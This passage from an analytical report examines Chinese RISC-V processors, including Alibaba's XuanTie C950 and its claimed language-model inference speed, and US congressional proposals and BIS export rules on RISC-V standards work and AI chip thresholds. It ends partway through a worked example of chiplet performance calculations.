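Alibaba's XuanTie line is the most widely used Chinese RISC-V family. XuanTie is a brand of processor cores (凤凰网, *阿里达摩院：玄铁芯片出货超60亿颗，首发车规增强芯片E908A*, 2026), so most of the chips that contain them come from Alibaba's customers. By early 2024, Alibaba had issued more than 800 licences to over 300 customers. According to 李's *玄铁RISC-V生态大会在沪举行,玄铁CPU已落地200多款量产芯片* (2026), more than 200 chip models with XuanTie cores had reached mass production by March 2026.

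These customers had shipped over 4 billion chips by early 2024 and over 6 billion by October 2026, an average of roughly 750 million a year between those dates. Most RISC-V chips have gone into products such as home appliances, sensors and industrial controllers. The 6 billion figure is therefore good evidence that Chinese companies trust RISC-V in cheap products, but it provides very little evidence about AI computing.

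The same caution applies to RISC-V's share of the world market, for which two Chinese experts gave conflicting figures at the same time. Ji quotes Ni Guangnan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, as saying that RISC-V already has 25% of the global processor market. According to 钛媒体's *阿里达摩院孟建熠：玄铁芯片目前已经稳定出货超60亿颗* (2026), Meng Jianyi of Alibaba cited a forecast by the research firm Omdia that RISC-V would reach about 25% of processor shipments in 2030.

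Omdia also expects RISC-V shipments to grow by nearly 30% a year until then. That makes it possible to work backwards to 2026:

| Growth in all processor shipments | RISC-V's share in 2026, if it reaches 25% in 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| 10% a year | 13% |
| 30% a year | 25% |

RISC-V could have a 25% share in both years only if the whole processor market also grew by about 30% a year, which is very unlikely. Based on Omdia's forecast, its share in 2026 was probably closer to 10%. Ni may have quoted the forecast without its date, or may have used a different count, such as the share of chips that contain any RISC-V core, which would include Nvidia's GPUs.

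Another research firm, SHD Group, expects 36 billion RISC-V devices to ship in 2031, with shipments growing 31.7% a year. If that rate applies from 2026, about 9 billion devices would ship that year, and XuanTie's 750 million would be about 8% of them. All these figures count a ten-cent controller the same as a server processor that costs thousands of dollars, so RISC-V's share of chip revenue is probably much smaller than its share of units.

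### An open core and a server chip

China's more ambitious designs take several forms, and only some of them are chips that a customer can buy.

| Design | Who develops it | What it is | Process | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XuanTie C950 | Alibaba's research arm, DAMO Academy | A core offered for licence | 5 nm | Undisclosed, reportedly TSMC |
| XiangShan Kunminghu | A team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences | An open core | Up to the user | Up to the user |
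| V100 | SpacemiT, with the XiangShan team | A server chip | Unclear | Unclear |

The Chinese Academy of Sciences began the XiangShan project in 2019, according to Notebookcheck's *China to encourage local use of open-source RISC-V chips*. The project's third-generation processor, Kunminghu, includes the vector and hypervisor extensions. Developers can run the design before it is manufactured by using an FPGA, a programmable chip that imitates the processor at a slower speed. QEMU's *BOSC Xiangshan Kunminghu FPGA prototype platform (xiangshan-kunminghu)* describes a software model of this prototype with up to 16 cores.

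Ji reports that China Mobile, China Telecom, ZTE, Alibaba and Tencent are helping to develop XiangShan's Kunminghu core. The telecoms and internet companies in this group buy huge numbers of servers, so they have an interest in a processor that no foreign licensor can refuse them. Alibaba's support is more surprising because XiangShan competes with its own XuanTie cores. Like any large buyer, it may want a second option.

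Because XiangShan's code is public, the project gives China no exclusive advantage. An American or Indian company may use the core on the same terms as a Chinese one.

SpacemiT released its V100 chip with the XiangShan team in October 2026. Ji calls it the first general-purpose chip to meet the full set of RISC-V server specifications, so it can run a standard operating system. SpacemiT says it developed the most important design IP itself, and it sells the V100 in servers for general computing, AI and storage. The company has also contributed its work on virtual machines to the international open-source projects that server software depends on.

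Meeting the specifications is an achievement, but they set no minimum speed. A buyer would want to know who makes the chip and how it performs in benchmarks against current x86 and Arm servers. If the foundry is TSMC or Samsung, the supply depends on American rules for foreign foundries, and if it is SMIC, the V100 competes with Huawei's accelerators for scarce capacity.

### How fast the C950 is

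Alibaba presented the C950 in March 2026 as the fastest RISC-V processor in the world. CNX Software's *Alibaba XuanTie C950* (2026) describes it as processor IP, a design that customers can put into their own chips in clusters of up to eight cores. This is more precise than "chip", the term used in many news reports. Each core can decode eight instructions at once, runs at up to 3.2 gigahertz and conforms to the RVA23 profile.

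Alibaba gives the core a score of more than 70 on SPECint2006, a set of test programs that measures how fast one core handles ordinary whole-number work. That is about three times the score of Alibaba's earlier C920. CNX Software also lists a score of at least 22 per gigahertz, which comes to at least 70.4 at 3.2 GHz. However, the test's publisher retired SPECint2006 in 2018, and companies now normally use the 2017 version.

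Sharwood (2026), in *Alibaba delivers RISC-V server chip optimized to run China’s top AI models*, reports a less flattering outside analysis based on the newer test. Laurie Kirk, a Google researcher, placed the C950 nearly level with Apple's M1, a 2020 laptop chip that TSMC also made at 5 nanometres. Alibaba's core therefore performs about as well as Apple's did more than five years earlier on a similar process. That is still a big step for RISC-V, and the C950 is fast enough for a lot of server work.

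Alibaba said it had verified the C950 on a 5-nanometre process but, as Reuters noted, did not name the factory. TrendForce's *Alibaba Unveils RISC-V XuanTie C950 CPU for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Nikkei's sources said TSMC might be the manufacturer. If TSMC is the manufacturer, Alibaba has avoided needing an Arm licence but still needs a Taiwanese foundry that must follow US export rules. The same report cites analysts who think limited manufacturing capacity will keep Alibaba from making the processor in large numbers.

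The C950 also depends on unfinished or foreign standards. Its optional matrix unit uses Alibaba's own version (0.5) of the Attached Matrix Extension, so customers may have to adapt their software when RISC-V International finishes the official one. The cores connect to the rest of a chip through AMBA, a family of interfaces that Arm owns and lets others use without royalties.

### Thirty tokens a second

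In August 2026 Alibaba announced that the C950 could run Qwen3.8-27B, one of its own open language models, without a GPU. The model has 27 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. ITBear科技资讯's *玄铁RISC-V处理器助力Qwen3.8-27B 高效适配 推动大模型多场景落地应用* (2026) explains how the processor divides the work:

- The matrix unit multiplies the large matrices in the model's attention and feed-forward layers, which account for most of the arithmetic.
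- The vector unit handles smaller steps, such as rescaling numbers between layers and encoding the position of each word.
- The ordinary cores control the process and do whatever fits neither unit.

With 64 cores, this reportedly produces 30 tokens a second, and the first token appears within 1.9 seconds.

It is doubtful whether a physical 64-core chip achieved this speed. *阿里玄铁C950成全球首款原生运行27B大模型的RISC-V服务器CPU* (钟, 2026) says the speed was measured and describes the C950 as a 64-core chip made by TSMC. ITBear科技资讯 attributes the speed to a "64-core configuration" and mentions successful tests without saying what hardware they used. Neither article identifies a test machine or gives its memory, its power use or the model's numerical precision.

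Alibaba says it verified the design at 5 nanometres, which suggests that some test silicon exists but does not show that anyone has joined eight clusters of eight cores on one chip and connected enough memory to them. The figure of 30 tokens a second could come from such a machine, or from a smaller chip or an emulator with the results scaled up. Until Alibaba or a customer publishes the test set-up, the figure is best treated as the company's estimate of what a 64-core C950 can do.

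The memory traffic shows whether that estimate is plausible. Since the processor reads nearly all of the model's parameters, or weights, for each token, the bandwidth it needs for one user is the size of the model times the number of tokens per second:

| Precision of the weights | Size of the model | Bandwidth for 30 tokens a second | Most that a B200 could manage with 8 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
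| 8 bits | 27 GB | 810 GB/s | 296 tokens a second |
| 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 405 GB/s | 593 tokens a second |

One channel of DDR5, the usual server memory, transfers 8 bytes at a time. At 6.4 billion transfers a second, 12 channels supply 12 × 8 × 6.4 = 614 GB/s. If the processor uses two-thirds of that bandwidth, it is enough for 30 tokens a second with 4-bit weights. Reaching the same speed with 8-bit weights would take the full bandwidth of 16 channels. A large server processor without HBM could therefore reach the speed that Alibaba reports, most easily with 4-bit weights.

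Speculative decoding can reduce the traffic. A small add-on to the model predicts several tokens ahead, and the full model checks them together, so it may produce more than one token each time it reads its weights. In Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8-27B → CMF*, the technique raised the speed with 4-bit weights from 48.7 to 76 tokens a second on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card. With the same gain, the C950 would need about 520 GB/s at 8 bits or 260 GB/s at 4.

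ITBear科技资讯 also reports that a far larger Qwen model reaches 7.2 tokens a second on the same hardware, which allows a rough check. This model has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 95 billion for each token. Reading those from memory takes 95 × 7.2 = 684 GB/s at 8 bits and 342 GB/s at 4 bits, about 16% less than for the smaller model. The two results are consistent with a single machine limited by its memory bandwidth, but they would also be consistent if Alibaba had calculated both from one assumed bandwidth instead of measuring them.

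The time to the first token is harder to judge because it depends on the length of the prompt. A 1,000-token prompt takes about 54 trillion operations, so finishing it in 1.9 seconds would require 28 trillion a second. A 100-token prompt would require a tenth of that.

Other hardware runs the smaller model at similar or higher speeds:

| Hardware | Tokens a second for one user |
|---|---|
| C950 with 64 cores, as reported | 30 |
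| Mini PC with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | up to 24.5, with speculative decoding |
| AMD Radeon AI PRO R9700 graphics card | up to 51.8 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090, 8-bit weights | 33 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090, 4-bit weights | 48.7 |

The AMD figures come from AMD (2026). At best, a 64-core server processor made at 5 nanometres would write about as fast as a small desktop computer or a gaming card. Nvidia's B200 has 10 to 20 times the bandwidth the C950 would need.

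A server processor can, however, hold much more memory than these cheaper devices. The 2.4-trillion-parameter model takes up at least 1,200 GB at 4 bits, far more than the 32 GB on an RTX 5090. A company running such a model privately for a few patient users might accept 7.2 tokens a second, but a cloud company would not. On the same model, LMSYS (2026) reports 5,126 tokens a second per Nvidia GPU, about 700 times as many, in a large system that serves many requests together.

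The C950 is therefore most useful to China as a host processor. It could replace x86 or Arm processors in servers that hold Chinese accelerators, and it could run small models when no accelerator is available.

### Which Chinese accelerators use RISC-V

China's leading AI chips do not depend on RISC-V for their main calculations. Huawei designed its own instruction set for the AI cores in its Ascend accelerators, and Cambricon did the same for its chips. Huawei's usual host processor, Kunpeng, uses the Arm instruction set. Nvidia follows the same pattern. Huawei and Cambricon may also use small RISC-V controllers without advertising them.

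Architects' Tech Alliance's *Eight Chinese AI Chips Achieve Day‑Zero DeepSeek‑V4 Compatibility* lists eight Chinese makers whose chips could run DeepSeek's V4 model on the day of its release: Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads, Kunlun, MetaX, Iluvatar and Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head. The list is a rough guide to the main companies in this market, and none of them built its accelerator business on RISC-V. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B model gives RISC-V hardware no exclusive advantage, because it also runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, for which vLLM-Ascend's *Qwen3.8 27B* provides instructions.

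Alibaba keeps the two product lines separate. Reuters describes T-Head's Zhenwu 810E as its chip for training and running AI models, and XuanTie as its line for cloud systems and AI agents. According to TrendForce, T-Head had delivered 470,000 chips by February 2026 and was earning over 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) a year. Shipments of the Zhenwu series had passed 560,000 by December, according to ITBear科技资讯's *阿里平头哥八年芯片路 真武系列出货超56万片* (2026). Alibaba, which has done the most for RISC-V in China, thus sells its AI computing power mainly under the Zhenwu name.

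RISC-V is more visible in smaller companies' products. EVAS Intelligence designs AI chips around it, and Lanxin combines RISC-V processors with AI circuits. Jiangyuan's D20 accelerator uses XuanTie cores, as does the RK1828 from Rockchip, which mostly supplies makers of consumer and industrial devices. According to ITBear科技资讯, both chips can run Qwen3.8-27B, and the intended uses include robots, factories and cars.

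An open instruction set gives a chip company little protection once a government objects to the company. Sophgo could still use RISC-V after it lost access to TSMC, the world's leading foundry. It had sold one of the first large RISC-V server chips, the SG2042, which has 64 of Alibaba's C920 cores, and it also designed AI accelerators. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in October 2024, after investigators found a chip matching one Sophgo had ordered inside a Huawei Ascend accelerator. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, but the United States put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

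Supporters of RISC-V accelerators in China often base their case on price. Sun Haitao, a manager at a China Mobile subsidiary, told an industry event in 2025 that a RISC-V system for 10 million yuan might offer only 30% of the performance of one from Nvidia or Huawei, but that buying three might still be cheaper. Three would provide 90% of the performance for 30 million yuan, which is cheaper per unit of performance if the rival system costs more than about 33 million.

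Using three weaker systems in place of one stronger one works less well for a country short of manufacturing capacity. The three systems take up more space, probably use more electricity, and may need about three times as many chips. Chinese foundries already cannot make enough advanced chips, so they would do better to use their capacity for the fastest designs available.

### Investors and the first listing

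Investors have nevertheless been funding Chinese RISC-V companies. Ji reports that EVAS raised almost 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) in 2026 at a valuation of nearly 15 billion yuan (about $2.2 billion). That valuation is close to the latest one for Rebellions. Lanxin also raised nearly 2 billion yuan across its B rounds, according to 投资界's *首发| 蓝芯算力完成B轮系列近20亿融资，用AI重新定义CPU* (2026).

Both sums exceed the $190 million estimated earlier for a first advanced accelerator, so either company could pay for one such chip, but neither has enough money to cover many mistakes or a long wait for customers. They also have to find a foundry, and some exhibitors at China's main RISC-V conference that October had delivered half of their orders or less.

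ESWIN Computing, a Beijing company, became what Ji calls the first RISC-V stock when it listed in Hong Kong. Most of its cornerstone investors, who commit to buying shares before a listing, were local state funds and industrial companies. The listing shows official support at least as clearly as private demand. TMTPost argues that investors no longer pay extra for Chinese chip companies just because they are rare, and now want to see results. ESWIN's accounts should show whether a company can earn money from RISC-V chips in China without relying on its backers.

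Chinese RISC-V chips can contain American intellectual property. ESWIN's EIC7700X, a chip for small computers and AI devices, has four cores licensed from SiFive in California. If the US government banned such licences, ESWIN could use a XuanTie or XiangShan core in its next chip.

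## Proposals in Congress to restrict work on RISC-V

The US government could try to stop SiFive from licensing its private core designs to a company like ESWIN, but it cannot take back the RISC-V specification, which anyone can download. Members of Congress have therefore proposed restricting Americans who develop the standard with Chinese companies. As of early December 2026, they had made these proposals in letters and press statements, which have no legal force. No member appears to have introduced a bill that names RISC-V.

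### What the export rules leave out

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS writes and enforces, apply only to items and activities that are "subject to the EAR". Nobody needs a licence from BIS to share information that falls outside the regulations.

The BIS export rules do not cover published technology. Posting a document on an open website counts as publishing it, as does handing it out freely at a conference that the interested public can attend. RISC-V's finished manuals easily qualify. Requiring a licence to send them to Huawei would achieve nothing, since Huawei can download them.

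Some published material is still subject to export controls, including some encryption software and files that a machine tool can use directly to make a gun. BIS also points out that this part of its rules describes how far it has used its legal authority, rather than the limits of that authority. It might therefore be able to make another exception for chip technology without a new law.

A separate exemption covers work on standards, which usually starts with drafts that nobody has published. It has two conditions:

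- The technology must be of low sensitivity. This mostly means that it is on no control list, or that BIS controls it only for anti-terrorism reasons. Some encryption and spacecraft technology also qualifies.
- The work must be for a published standard, or for one that the participants intend to publish.

The exemption covers writing, revising and interpreting a standard, as well as testing whether products conform to it.

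### A proposal with Huawei in the room

Suppose the start-up decides that its private `mmul` instruction would attract more software as part of a common standard. One of its engineers, an American in California, proposes it to a RISC-V working group, and a Huawei engineer is at the meeting. The law treats different parts of their conversation differently:

| What the American engineer does | How the rules apply | Licence needed? |
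|---|---|---|
| Quotes the RISC-V manual | The manual is published | No |
| Presents an unpublished draft of `mmul`, with its format and what it does | The standards exemption applies if the draft is of low sensitivity and the group intends to publish the result | No |
| Explains the circuits inside the start-up's advanced matrix unit | The technology is probably too sensitive for the exemption | Yes |
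| Gives Huawei unpublished code for a private side project | The code has nothing to do with a standard | Yes, even if it is on no control list |

The last row follows from Huawei being on the Entity List. Americans need a licence to send Huawei anything subject to the regulations, however ordinary.

If the Huawei engineer is a Chinese citizen working in the United States, explaining the matrix unit's circuits is a deemed export, which the law treats as an export to China. The rule uses the listener's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so a person who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. If the engineer joins by video from Shenzhen, the explanation is an ordinary export. Neither rule applies to the `mmul` draft, because the draft is not subject to the regulations.

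BIS can also control what Americans do, wherever they are and whatever they share. It uses this power to restrict help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and some military intelligence. According to CSET, the October 2022 chip controls extended it to Americans who service chipmaking equipment in China. These restrictions do not cover proposing an instruction for a public standard, but BIS would most likely use this power if it wanted to keep Americans out of the working group.

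Adding more Chinese companies to the Entity List would have less effect on standards work. If BIS listed Alibaba, for example, the start-up could still present `mmul` at a meeting Alibaba attends, because the exemption applies regardless of who is present. The start-up would need a licence to exchange other unpublished technology with Alibaba.

Ansgar Baums, an adviser at the consultancy Sinolytics, argues in Export Compliance Daily's *Expect US Export Control 'Crackdown' on Open Source Tech, Consultant Says* that listing the main Chinese contributors would block American companies from open-source projects and would be "pretty easy to do". This overstates the legal effect on standards work, because BIS would also have to narrow its exemption for that work. But companies may be more cautious than the law requires, as they were when BIS listed Huawei.

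### How the Huawei listing led to the exemption

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List on 16 May 2019. Huawei was active in many standards bodies, and American companies could not be sure whether a technical remark in a meeting counted as an export to it. A notice in the Federal Register (2024) recounts how BIS spent the next five years dealing with the problem:

1. In May 2019 it issued a temporary licence that let American companies work on 5G mobile standards alongside Huawei. The licence ran until August 2020.
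2. In June 2020 it allowed them to release some low-level technology to Huawei inside recognised standards organisations.
3. In September 2022 it extended this to other companies listed under the same section of the rules as Huawei, and shifted the test from the type of organisation to the type of activity. But since June 2020 it had added over 400 organisations to the list under other sections, and the new rule left them out.
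4. In July 2024 it took low-level standards work out of the regulations altogether, so companies no longer had to check who else was in the meeting.

In the meantime, American companies had stopped sharing information in some standards bodies, and those bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to meet. One organisation told BIS that its lawyers would probably stop it from attending any meeting where a company on the Entity List might be present. BIS concluded that the danger to national security from losing American leadership in standards "far outweighs" the risk of releasing low-level technology.

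BIS based this largely on comments from companies and standards bodies, which naturally prefer lighter rules, and it gave no figures for how much influence Americans had lost. It could also narrow the exemption quickly, because the law behind the export rules lets it act without advance notice, as it did when it issued the 2024 rule.

BIS also explained in the notice that a standard can count as published even if readers must pay to join an organisation, provided that any interested member of the public could join. This helps the UCIe Consortium, but readers may not pass on its free evaluation copy, which weakens the case that the copy is published. An American engineer therefore has a stronger legal position in a RISC-V working group than in a UCIe one.

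### Statements, letters and one known reply

The campaign began in October 2023 with statements from four members of Congress to Reuters, whose report appeared in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper:

- Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House Select Committee on China, wanted the Commerce Department to require a licence before any American person or company worked with Chinese organisations on RISC-V.
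- Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted BIS to act and said he would pursue legislation if it did not.
- Marco Rubio, a Republican senator, wanted export controls to cover open-source chip architecture.
- Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, feared that export-control laws could not deal with open-source technology and called for "a dramatic paradigm shift".

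In *Understanding “RISC-y Business”*, a blog post from the same month, Mitchell (2023) suggests why legislators chose RISC-V. Mitchell argues that repealing the whole exemption for open technology would do enormous damage to software companies, which would fight back. RISC-V was the only open hardware project Mitchell had seen anyone discuss as a matter of national security, so legislators could target it separately.

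On 1 November, Gallagher, Rubio and 16 colleagues, five of them Democrats, wrote to Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. They argued that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already allows her department to require a licence from Americans who engage with China on RISC-V "or other instruction set architecture" (House Select Committee on China, 2023). That wording would also cover Arm and x86. The committee's announcement, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on Safeguarding American Chip Design* (2023), calls Western dominance of chip design a chokepoint that the United States had used in its export controls.

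The members did not define "engaging" or say whether the department should normally grant or refuse the licences, and the amount of disruption would depend on both. Under a broad definition, Nvidia and Google would need licences to attend meetings of RISC-V International's technical steering committee, where Huawei and Tencent also have seats. Even if the department granted the licences, delays could shut people out. If a licence took six weeks, an engineer who applied when a draft came out would miss the whole 30-day public comment period.

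The members asked for answers by 1 December 2023. The Commerce Department replied in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks and whether it had suitable powers to address them, according to the South China Morning Post's *US is reviewing risks of China’s use of open-source RISC-V chip technology*. It said it would have to be careful not to harm American companies in international groups that work on RISC-V. Three months later, BIS widened the standards exemption.

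Gallagher left Congress that April and Rubio in January 2025, but Warner returned to the subject on 30 September 2025. In a letter to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, Warner (2025) made three requests:

- BIS should look more closely at open-source and standards bodies, especially those that give Chinese companies a role in governance.
- It should consider using its deemed-export authority when American companies contribute to projects in which Chinese companies on the Entity List, or on a separate list of people denied export privileges, hold such roles.
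- It should identify the important open-source and standards bodies in key technologies and write guidance for American companies that take part in them or use their technology.

It is unclear whether BIS answered. The rules still contained the standards exemption in full on 17 August 2026.

Congress has been more willing to legislate on finished chips than on RISC-V. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block exports of advanced AI chips to adversaries, according to Lawfare.

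### What Warner's request would require

Senator Mark Warner's proposal is narrower than Gallagher's. He wants BIS to keep leaving most open-source technology alone, according to his office's *Warner Pushes Trump Administration to Address U.S. Companies Enabling PRC Technology Advances* (2025). The proposal targets membership organisations led by companies. His office considers some of these organisations open source in name only and more like "economic cartels".

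Deemed-export authority applies only to technology that is subject to the regulations, and the `mmul` draft is not. BIS would have to narrow the 2024 exemption, for instance by withdrawing it from any standards body with a listed company on its board, before the American engineer would need a licence to show Huawei the draft. Warner's letter does not mention the exemption.

RISC-V International could then get around the rule by removing listed companies from its governing bodies while letting them stay as ordinary members. Warner might consider that a success, but it would change less than it seems to, because unlisted Chinese companies could keep their seats and ordinary members could still read the drafts. It might also lead Chinese companies to put their effort into their own standard.

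The same test could affect other parts of an accelerator. Warner's letter also names the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees the main framework for AI software, and the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, which writes a standard for linking computers in large clusters. The letter does not mention UCIe, but Alibaba joined the UCIe Consortium's board in 2022. If BIS put Alibaba on the Entity List while it held that seat, the test would cover UCIe too.

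### Three claims in the letters

The 2023 letter states that China accounted for 50% of the RISC-V chips shipped in 2022. The figure comes from an article by Ni Guangnan, a Chinese academician and one of RISC-V's best-known promoters in China. His later estimate of RISC-V's world market share looks much too high. Still, the 50% figure is plausible for cheap chips, since Alibaba's customers alone had shipped more than 4 billion chips with XuanTie cores by early 2024.

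It is less clear whether China's 50% share refers to chips designed by Chinese companies, made in Chinese factories or bought by Chinese customers. Counting cores instead of chips would increase Nvidia's share, because Nvidia puts many RISC-V cores in each of its products. Neither count gives China's share of the advanced processors that export controls target.

Warner states that Chinese companies make up nearly half of RISC-V International's board, but cites no source. The figure is close to the Chinese Academy of Engineering's count of premier members, half of whom were Chinese in 2025, but a premier member does not necessarily have a board seat. Even if Warner is right, Chinese companies could not win a simple majority vote alone, and Alibaba and Huawei are competitors that may want different things. Chinese companies voting together could still delay or block a proposal if the other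 board members disagreed with each other.

The claim about Biren, a Chinese AI chip company on the Entity List, is the weakest of the three. The House members write that Biren is "reportedly working with RISC-V technology" and cite a 2022 CSIS article, but they do not explain what Biren uses RISC-V for. If Biren uses it for small control cores, as Nvidia does, those cores do none of the matrix arithmetic that makes an AI chip worth restricting.

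In a 2025 opinion article in The Washington Times, Jared Whitley, a former White House and Senate staffer, writes that Chinese state agencies and sanctioned institutes put at least $50 million into RISC-V from 2018 to 2023, that start-ups raised over $1.1 billion, and that Chinese organisations have filed more than 2,500 related patents. He gives no sources for these figures. If they are right, the state's $50 million would have covered about a quarter of the rough budget given earlier for one advanced accelerator. The private money is a better sign of how seriously Chinese companies take RISC-V.

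### The case for restriction

The better argument for restriction concerns general-purpose processors. CSET opposes restriction, but its explanation of this argument is clearer than the one in the letters. BIS requires a licence for chips above a set level of performance and does not intend to raise that level as chips improve, so general-purpose processors will probably reach it one day. If server processors now had a sixteenth of that performance and doubled it every two years, they would reach the limit in eight years. By then, Chinese companies that had switched to RISC-V would no longer need Western processor designs.

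Alibaba's C950 core is some evidence for this. Arm had reportedly turned Alibaba down, and the C950 gave the company a server design of its own. If a government waits until Chinese factories can make such processors in large numbers, it will be too late, because the designs and the software will already exist.

American engineers also share knowledge that does not appear in the standard. Suppose the start-up's engineer tells the working group that an earlier version of `mmul` kept its results in ordinary registers and ran at half the speed. The final specification will contain only the version that worked, but the Huawei engineer now knows which design to avoid, which may save months of work. One such remark helps little, but many can add up over the years that a working group may last.

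Software is probably a bigger contribution. A Chinese server processor is much more useful if it can run the same operating systems and programs as other server processors, and American companies have done much of the work to make that possible. Whitley criticises Nvidia in particular for planning to bring its CUDA software to RISC-V processors.

The companies also have no reason to take into account any loss of American leverage over China, because the government bears it. Warner points out that American firms supported open standards partly to avoid paying licence fees to other American or allied firms. Economists would call the loss of leverage an externality, a normal reason for governments to regulate.

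Whitley's warning that a compromised RISC-V chip could give Beijing a way into a power grid is a less persuasive reason to restrict standards work. A hidden weakness would most likely be in a chip's circuits or built-in software, so a Chinese-made Arm chip would carry the same risk. Whitley's proposal to review RISC-V hardware in critical supply chains therefore makes sense, and it would not require Americans to leave any working groups, but the review should cover hardware with any instruction set.

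### The replies and where they are weak

Opponents of restriction often point out that RISC-V is already public and that, as CSIS notes, its members need not share anything confidential. CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership* argues that openness by itself is not a risk. These points are a strong reply to anyone who wants to keep the specification from China, but a weaker one to the argument about know-how, because engineers can reveal useful information that they aren't required to share.

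A restriction would mainly deprive Chinese companies of American help with later extensions, especially the matrix extensions that matter most for AI. The delay even to those might be short, because Alibaba has already built a processor core around its own version of one of them. Chinese companies would keep their own cores and engineers, along with everything in the RVA23 profile, because ratified extensions do not change.

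RISC-V International is in Switzerland, where BIS cannot stop it from publishing standards or admitting Chinese members, as CSET and CSIS both stress. But Gallagher and Warner proposed to regulate Americans rather than the organisation itself, and Americans must obey US law in Switzerland too. Kevin Wolf, an export-control lawyer and former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that governments regulate open discussion of technology less often than physical products, but that it is not impossible.

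CSET also warns that start-ups might leave the United States to escape the rules. If the rules covered American citizens wherever they worked, a start-up that moved would also have to replace its American engineers, which few founders would want to do.

The Huawei episode gives more support to the warning that American companies would lose influence. A vote on a standard can be worth a lot of money. If others settled the matrix extensions without an American company, it might have to redesign a chip, as the EPAC team did. CSET expects Chinese firms to continue the work in that case. BIS also worried in 2024 that American companies would have to redesign products to fit standards they had no part in writing.

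Even so, RISC-V differs from 5G because phones and networks have to follow the same 5G standard to communicate, whereas a company can build an accelerator with private instructions and use its compiler to hide them. An American accelerator maker that lost its vote would therefore suffer less than a telecoms company did. The loss would do more harm to a maker of RISC-V server processors, which have to run other people's software.

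Calista Redmond, then the chief executive of RISC-V International, replied to the first statements in October 2023, warning that splitting the standard would lead to "incompatible solutions that duplicate effort and close off markets" (Tom's Hardware, *RISC-V Responds to U.S. Lawmakers*). Supporters of restriction could answer that they partly want this incompatibility, because a Chinese version of RISC-V that could not run Western software would be less useful to China. But if Chinese companies do ship half of all RISC-V chips, many software developers would support the Chinese version anyway, and the cost of maintaining two versions would fall on American companies too. Nobody has published a good estimate of which side would lose more.

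Some of the strongest objections come from people with a commercial interest. Jack Kang of SiFive, which makes its money from RISC-V, told Reuters that restrictions would be "like banning us from working on the internet". Nicholas Butts of Microsoft argued at the same event as Baums that export controls deprive American companies of revenue they would have spent on research. That is a fair objection to a ban on selling SiFive's cores to Chinese customers, but it matters less for standards meetings, which don't bring in revenue directly.

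Opponents of the proposals have the better case on AI accelerators. The proposals would burden American companies to slow the spread of a standard whose processor cores do little of the arithmetic in leading AI chips, and Chinese designers lack manufacturing capacity and HBM far more than they lack an instruction set. The case is closer for server processors, where RISC-V replaces an important licence, but even there a restriction in 2026 would come after the most useful parts of the standard were finished.

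CSET would prefer the government to support American companies that use RISC-V and help write it. CSIS sees a parallel with open AI models, where governments can also either restrict the technology or compete to lead it. American public research already uses RISC-V, including in work on spaceflight computers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. But if the government paid for better open-source compilers for RISC-V servers, SpacemiT's customers in China would benefit as much as SiFive's in California, a drawback that neither think tank addresses.

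## What open designs change for controls on finished chips

Proposals to restrict RISC-V target engineers who are still writing the standard, while most existing American controls apply to the finished chip, whatever its instruction set. The entry for AI chips on the BIS control list, 3A090, covers graphics processors, neural processors and custom chips and sorts them by performance, so a fast RISC-V accelerator needs the same licence as an equally fast Nvidia chip.

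Open designs matter more for a newer kind of control, which depends on the designer building something into the chip.

### How the rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines two measures. The first, total processing performance (TPP), combines a chip's peak speed with the length of the numbers it multiplies:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

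MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second. Datasheets count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the advertised speed in TOPS (trillions of operations per second) or teraflops. A chip that reaches 600 TOPS with 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that reaches 300 teraflops with 16-bit numbers. If a chip handles several formats, its TPP is the highest result among them, excluding any speed gained by skipping zeros.

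The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. The area excludes dies with planar transistors, the flat type used in older processes, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap dies made on those processes.

| TPP | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Upper (3A090.a) |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Upper (3A090.a) |
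| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Lower (3A090.b) |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Lower (3A090.b) |

BIS set these thresholds in October 2023, and its later rules build on the same entry. BIS exempts chips below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres.

The formula is easy to apply to the chips described earlier:

| Chip | Speed × bit length | TPP | Density | Category |
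|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occamy | 0.88 × 64 | 56 | 0.4 | None |
| Tenstorrent Blackhole | 664 × 8 | 5,312 | Not needed | Upper |
| Rebellions Rebel-Quad | 2,000 × 8 | 16,000 | 12.5 | Upper |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 × 8 | 36,000 | 22.5 | Upper |

Blackhole uses RISC-V and Rebel-Quad uses UCIe, but both chips appear to be well inside the upper category. This is consistent with CSET's view that RISC-V was no threat to the AI chip controls.

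TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, which largely determines how fast a chip generates text for one user. Nvidia designed its H20 to fall below the thresholds. According to Khawam, the AI OVERWATCH Act would add limits on memory bandwidth that might cover the H20. It would also ban sales to China of any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that reached the bill's lower performance limits, so that companies could not keep designing new chips just below the upper limits.

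### Four chiplets in one package

Suppose the start-up builds an accelerator from four chiplets, each with 400 mm² of advanced silicon and 300 dense 8-bit TOPS (counted without skipping zeros).

- Each chiplet has a TPP of 300 × 8 = 2,400.
- The package has a TPP of 4 × 2,400 = 9,600.
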